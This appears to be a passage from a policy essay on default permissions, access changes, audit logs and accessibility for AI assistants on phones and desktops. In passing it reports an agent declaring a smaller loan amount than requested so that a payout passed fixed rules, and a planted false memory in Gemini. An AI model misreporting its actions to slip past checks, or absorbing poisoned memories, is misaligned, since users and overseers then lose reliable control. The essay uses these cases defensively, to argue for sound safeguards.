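| Control of apps | Off | Declared functions first; screen automation only in chosen apps | End of the task | Before steps that are hard to undo | Rules work better for functions than for clicks: moderate |
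| Long-term memory | Off, except for what the user asks it to remember | A visible list of facts, each with its source | 90 days unless renewed | For each fact taken from messages, files or the screen | Researchers planted a false memory in Gemini: weak. 90 days: judgement |
| System settings | On for harmless changes, such as brightness; off for the rest | One setting | One change | For security and connection settings | An assistant must never be able to change its own permissions: judgement |

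If the user has already allowed the assistant into the apps it needs, moving the dinner takes one approval. By making the request, the user permits the assistant to read the relevant email and the conversation with Lisa. The assistant prepares everything and shows Friday's table, the message and the $40 deposit on one screen, and the user approves them together by fingerprint. As with ChatGPT Wallet, a change to the deposit would need a new approval.

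When a request doesn't identify a conversation, such as a question about who recommended a certain film, the operating system could search all the chosen apps on the device and give the assistant only the matching passages. This would preserve much of Siri AI's usefulness while keeping the rest of the messages away from the model. Vendors would have to build these narrower permissions, because a setting that covers every message can't enforce them.

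The memory default is stricter than Apple's. *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* (Tom's Guide, July) found that the test version kept conversations indefinitely by default and synced them across the user's devices, although users could set a timer to delete them. Under the stricter default, the assistant may ask again whether Lisa is vegetarian unless the user tells it to remember.

### Rules for changing access

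An update shouldn't widen an assistant's access unless the user agrees to the change. If the user ignores the prompt, the narrower setting stays in place. Updates that only reduce access can take effect immediately.

Anthropic's change to Claude Code is a good test of this rule because it moved people who had never chosen a setting into auto mode. If Anthropic's results are right, waiting for each of them to choose would have left many with a less effective check. But a choice screen could have presented the same evidence while interrupting each person only once. The case for switching people automatically is also weaker for an assistant that also reads other people's messages.

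Withdrawing access should be as easy as granting it. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June, they found no way in the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them. Only six of the 21 research proposals Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

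Apple Intelligence raises a similar problem because it lacks a single off switch. A user quoted in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) says that people now have to turn the features off individually. Apple handles permission to train on recordings and text better. When the user turns on Siri AI, Apple offers the choices "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". A plain "No" would be better, since "Not Now" leaves Apple free to ask again.

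Users also need a log that the assistant cannot alter. Microsoft lists a tamper-evident log among its principles for Windows agents. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that writes its record before an action takes effect, so a crash can't leave an action without a record. Anyone with the log and a public key can check it later. In loan tests, the system's fixed rules refused every loan whose declared amount exceeded the limit, but the system paid out when the model had declared less than the applicant requested. An operating system should therefore record the actual message or payment request rather than rely on the assistant's description of it.

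Such a log would also be sensitive, so it should stay on the device and record which conversation the assistant opened without copying the text. Keeping it for 90 days would be more useful than the 24 hours Google plans, although the exact period is a judgement call.

The vendor should put its own assistant through the same tests as rival assistants and publish the results. That would fit Google's stated wish that its security and privacy practices become standards for every assistant on Android.

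### Would there be too many prompts?

Strict settings can backfire if they lead users to skip the checks. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Asking users to write rules in advance may not save much effort either. In Yan's study, rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The recommended defaults are instead meant to combine the important decisions into one approval at the end of a task.

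A vendor could also predict the user's answers to permission requests. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an assistant should share in imagined situations. People's preferences were fairly consistent, and a model predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. That could help an assistant decide which calendar to open, but even the high-confidence predictions were wrong about one time in 18, which is too often for payments or private messages. The study also relied on what participants said they would do, and some gave more or less permission than was appropriate.

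### Disabled users and the cost of caution

Cautious defaults burden some people more than others. In Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust*, Siân, who has cerebral palsy and limited dexterity in her hands, compares using ChatGPT to "having a personal assistant". Six settings pages may be a serious obstacle to her, even if another user would find them only a nuisance. *The end of the interface?*, from the British disability charity AbilityNet, says that a single spoken or typed instruction could replace much of the physical effort of using an app, and that help with banking could make disabled people more financially independent.

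Disability organisations aren't asking vendors to remove the checks. AbilityNet wants users to be able to review and confirm actions before the assistant takes them. It also warns that assistants may struggle with non-standard speech, and that replacing a form with a conversation removes the structure some people rely on. *The AI Quagmire* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind's survey of 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without, also reports both benefits, such as turning pictures into text, and problems with accuracy and privacy.

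Confirmation is particularly difficult when the user can't see the screen. A panel of 32 experts asked about AI and disability by the American Foundation for the Blind predicted that AI could describe pictures wrongly without its users noticing. A blind user who asks the assistant what is on the approval screen depends on the software that the screen is meant to check. The operating system, rather than the assistant, should read out the recipient and amount, using data from the app or the bank.

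Every choice should be available by voice, keyboard, switch control and screen reader, so that someone whose speech the phone misunderstands has another way to answer. Users who find repeated approvals tiring should be able to grant a longer permission for a particular purpose, such as messaging a carer. Reading texts aloud and letting an assistant analyse them should need separate permissions. On the iPhone, a user who excludes Messages from Siri AI currently loses both functions.

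These recommendations are judgements, and disabled users should test them before release. In a British poll of 1,032 disabled adults reported by McIvor (2026), 40% said that designing, developing and testing AI products with disabled people was key to making them accessible.

### Competition and paternalism

Some users might leave for a less careful product. Muse is popular despite the complaints about it. The risk is greatest for a small company whose assistant people can easily delete. Apple and Google have more room to be careful, since few people would replace a phone over its assistant's settings. A well-timed request for access may also drive away few users. Someone who has just asked about a message from Lisa can see why the assistant needs access, while someone setting up a phone has to guess why. No study has measured how many users a vendor would lose by shipping more careful defaults.

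Keeping access off by default leaves adults free to share their own data if the setting is easy to change, which addresses the objection that such a default is paternalistic. A vendor that turns access on is also choosing for everyone who doesn't respond. If a user has read a clear explanation and wants the assistant to search all their messages, the vendor should accept that and stop asking.

The fixed limits need a stronger justification because the user can't change them. A payment check outside the assistant and a log the assistant can't edit protect the user's decision from software that may have misunderstood it or come under someone else's control. Claude Code applies the same idea to refusals, since according to Anthropic, a rule that forbids an action still applies in the mode that bypasses approval prompts. The user's freedom is also a weaker argument against fixed limits when the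 data belongs partly to Lisa.

### Which measurements should change a default?

A vendor should decide in advance which results would make it loosen or tighten a setting, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away the inconvenient ones. The conditions below for changing a setting are judgements.

| Measurement | Loosen the default if | Tighten it if |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by a random sample of users who have seen what the assistant read | A large majority want the access on | Many turn it off |
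| Errors that researchers plant in approval screens, in tests people agreed to join | The errors show up just as often without the screen | People approve many of them |
| Attacks by outsiders who adapt to the defences | None succeeds in a very large test | Any attack sends out private data or money |
| Actions that users reverse or report | They are rare and easy to undo | They increase after an update |
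| Disabled users' success with ordinary tasks | A check stops them and a narrower permission would protect them as well | They can't detect the assistant's mistakes |

If people approve most of the planted errors, the vendor should reduce what the assistant can do after a careless approval, for example by lowering the payment limit, rather than just adding another prompt.

The attack test has to be large. If no attack succeeds in 30,000 independent attempts, the vendor can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 10,000. Even that rate could mean many victims with many users, so a good result supports loosening calendar access before payment access.

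*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires stopping a system after one completed harm in a high-consequence area until someone has reviewed it. Repeated near misses require a repair. Warnings that arrive faster than staff can review them are also a reason to escalate, because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". For an assistant, the vendor should suspend a feature after one attack that sends a user's messages to a stranger, even if thousands of other requests went well.

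*R-BED* also sets an expiry date for evidence, so a vendor that replaces the assistant's model should repeat the tests before giving the new model the old one's permissions. After a serious failure, people outside the team that made the fix should verify that it works before the vendor restores the assistant's access.
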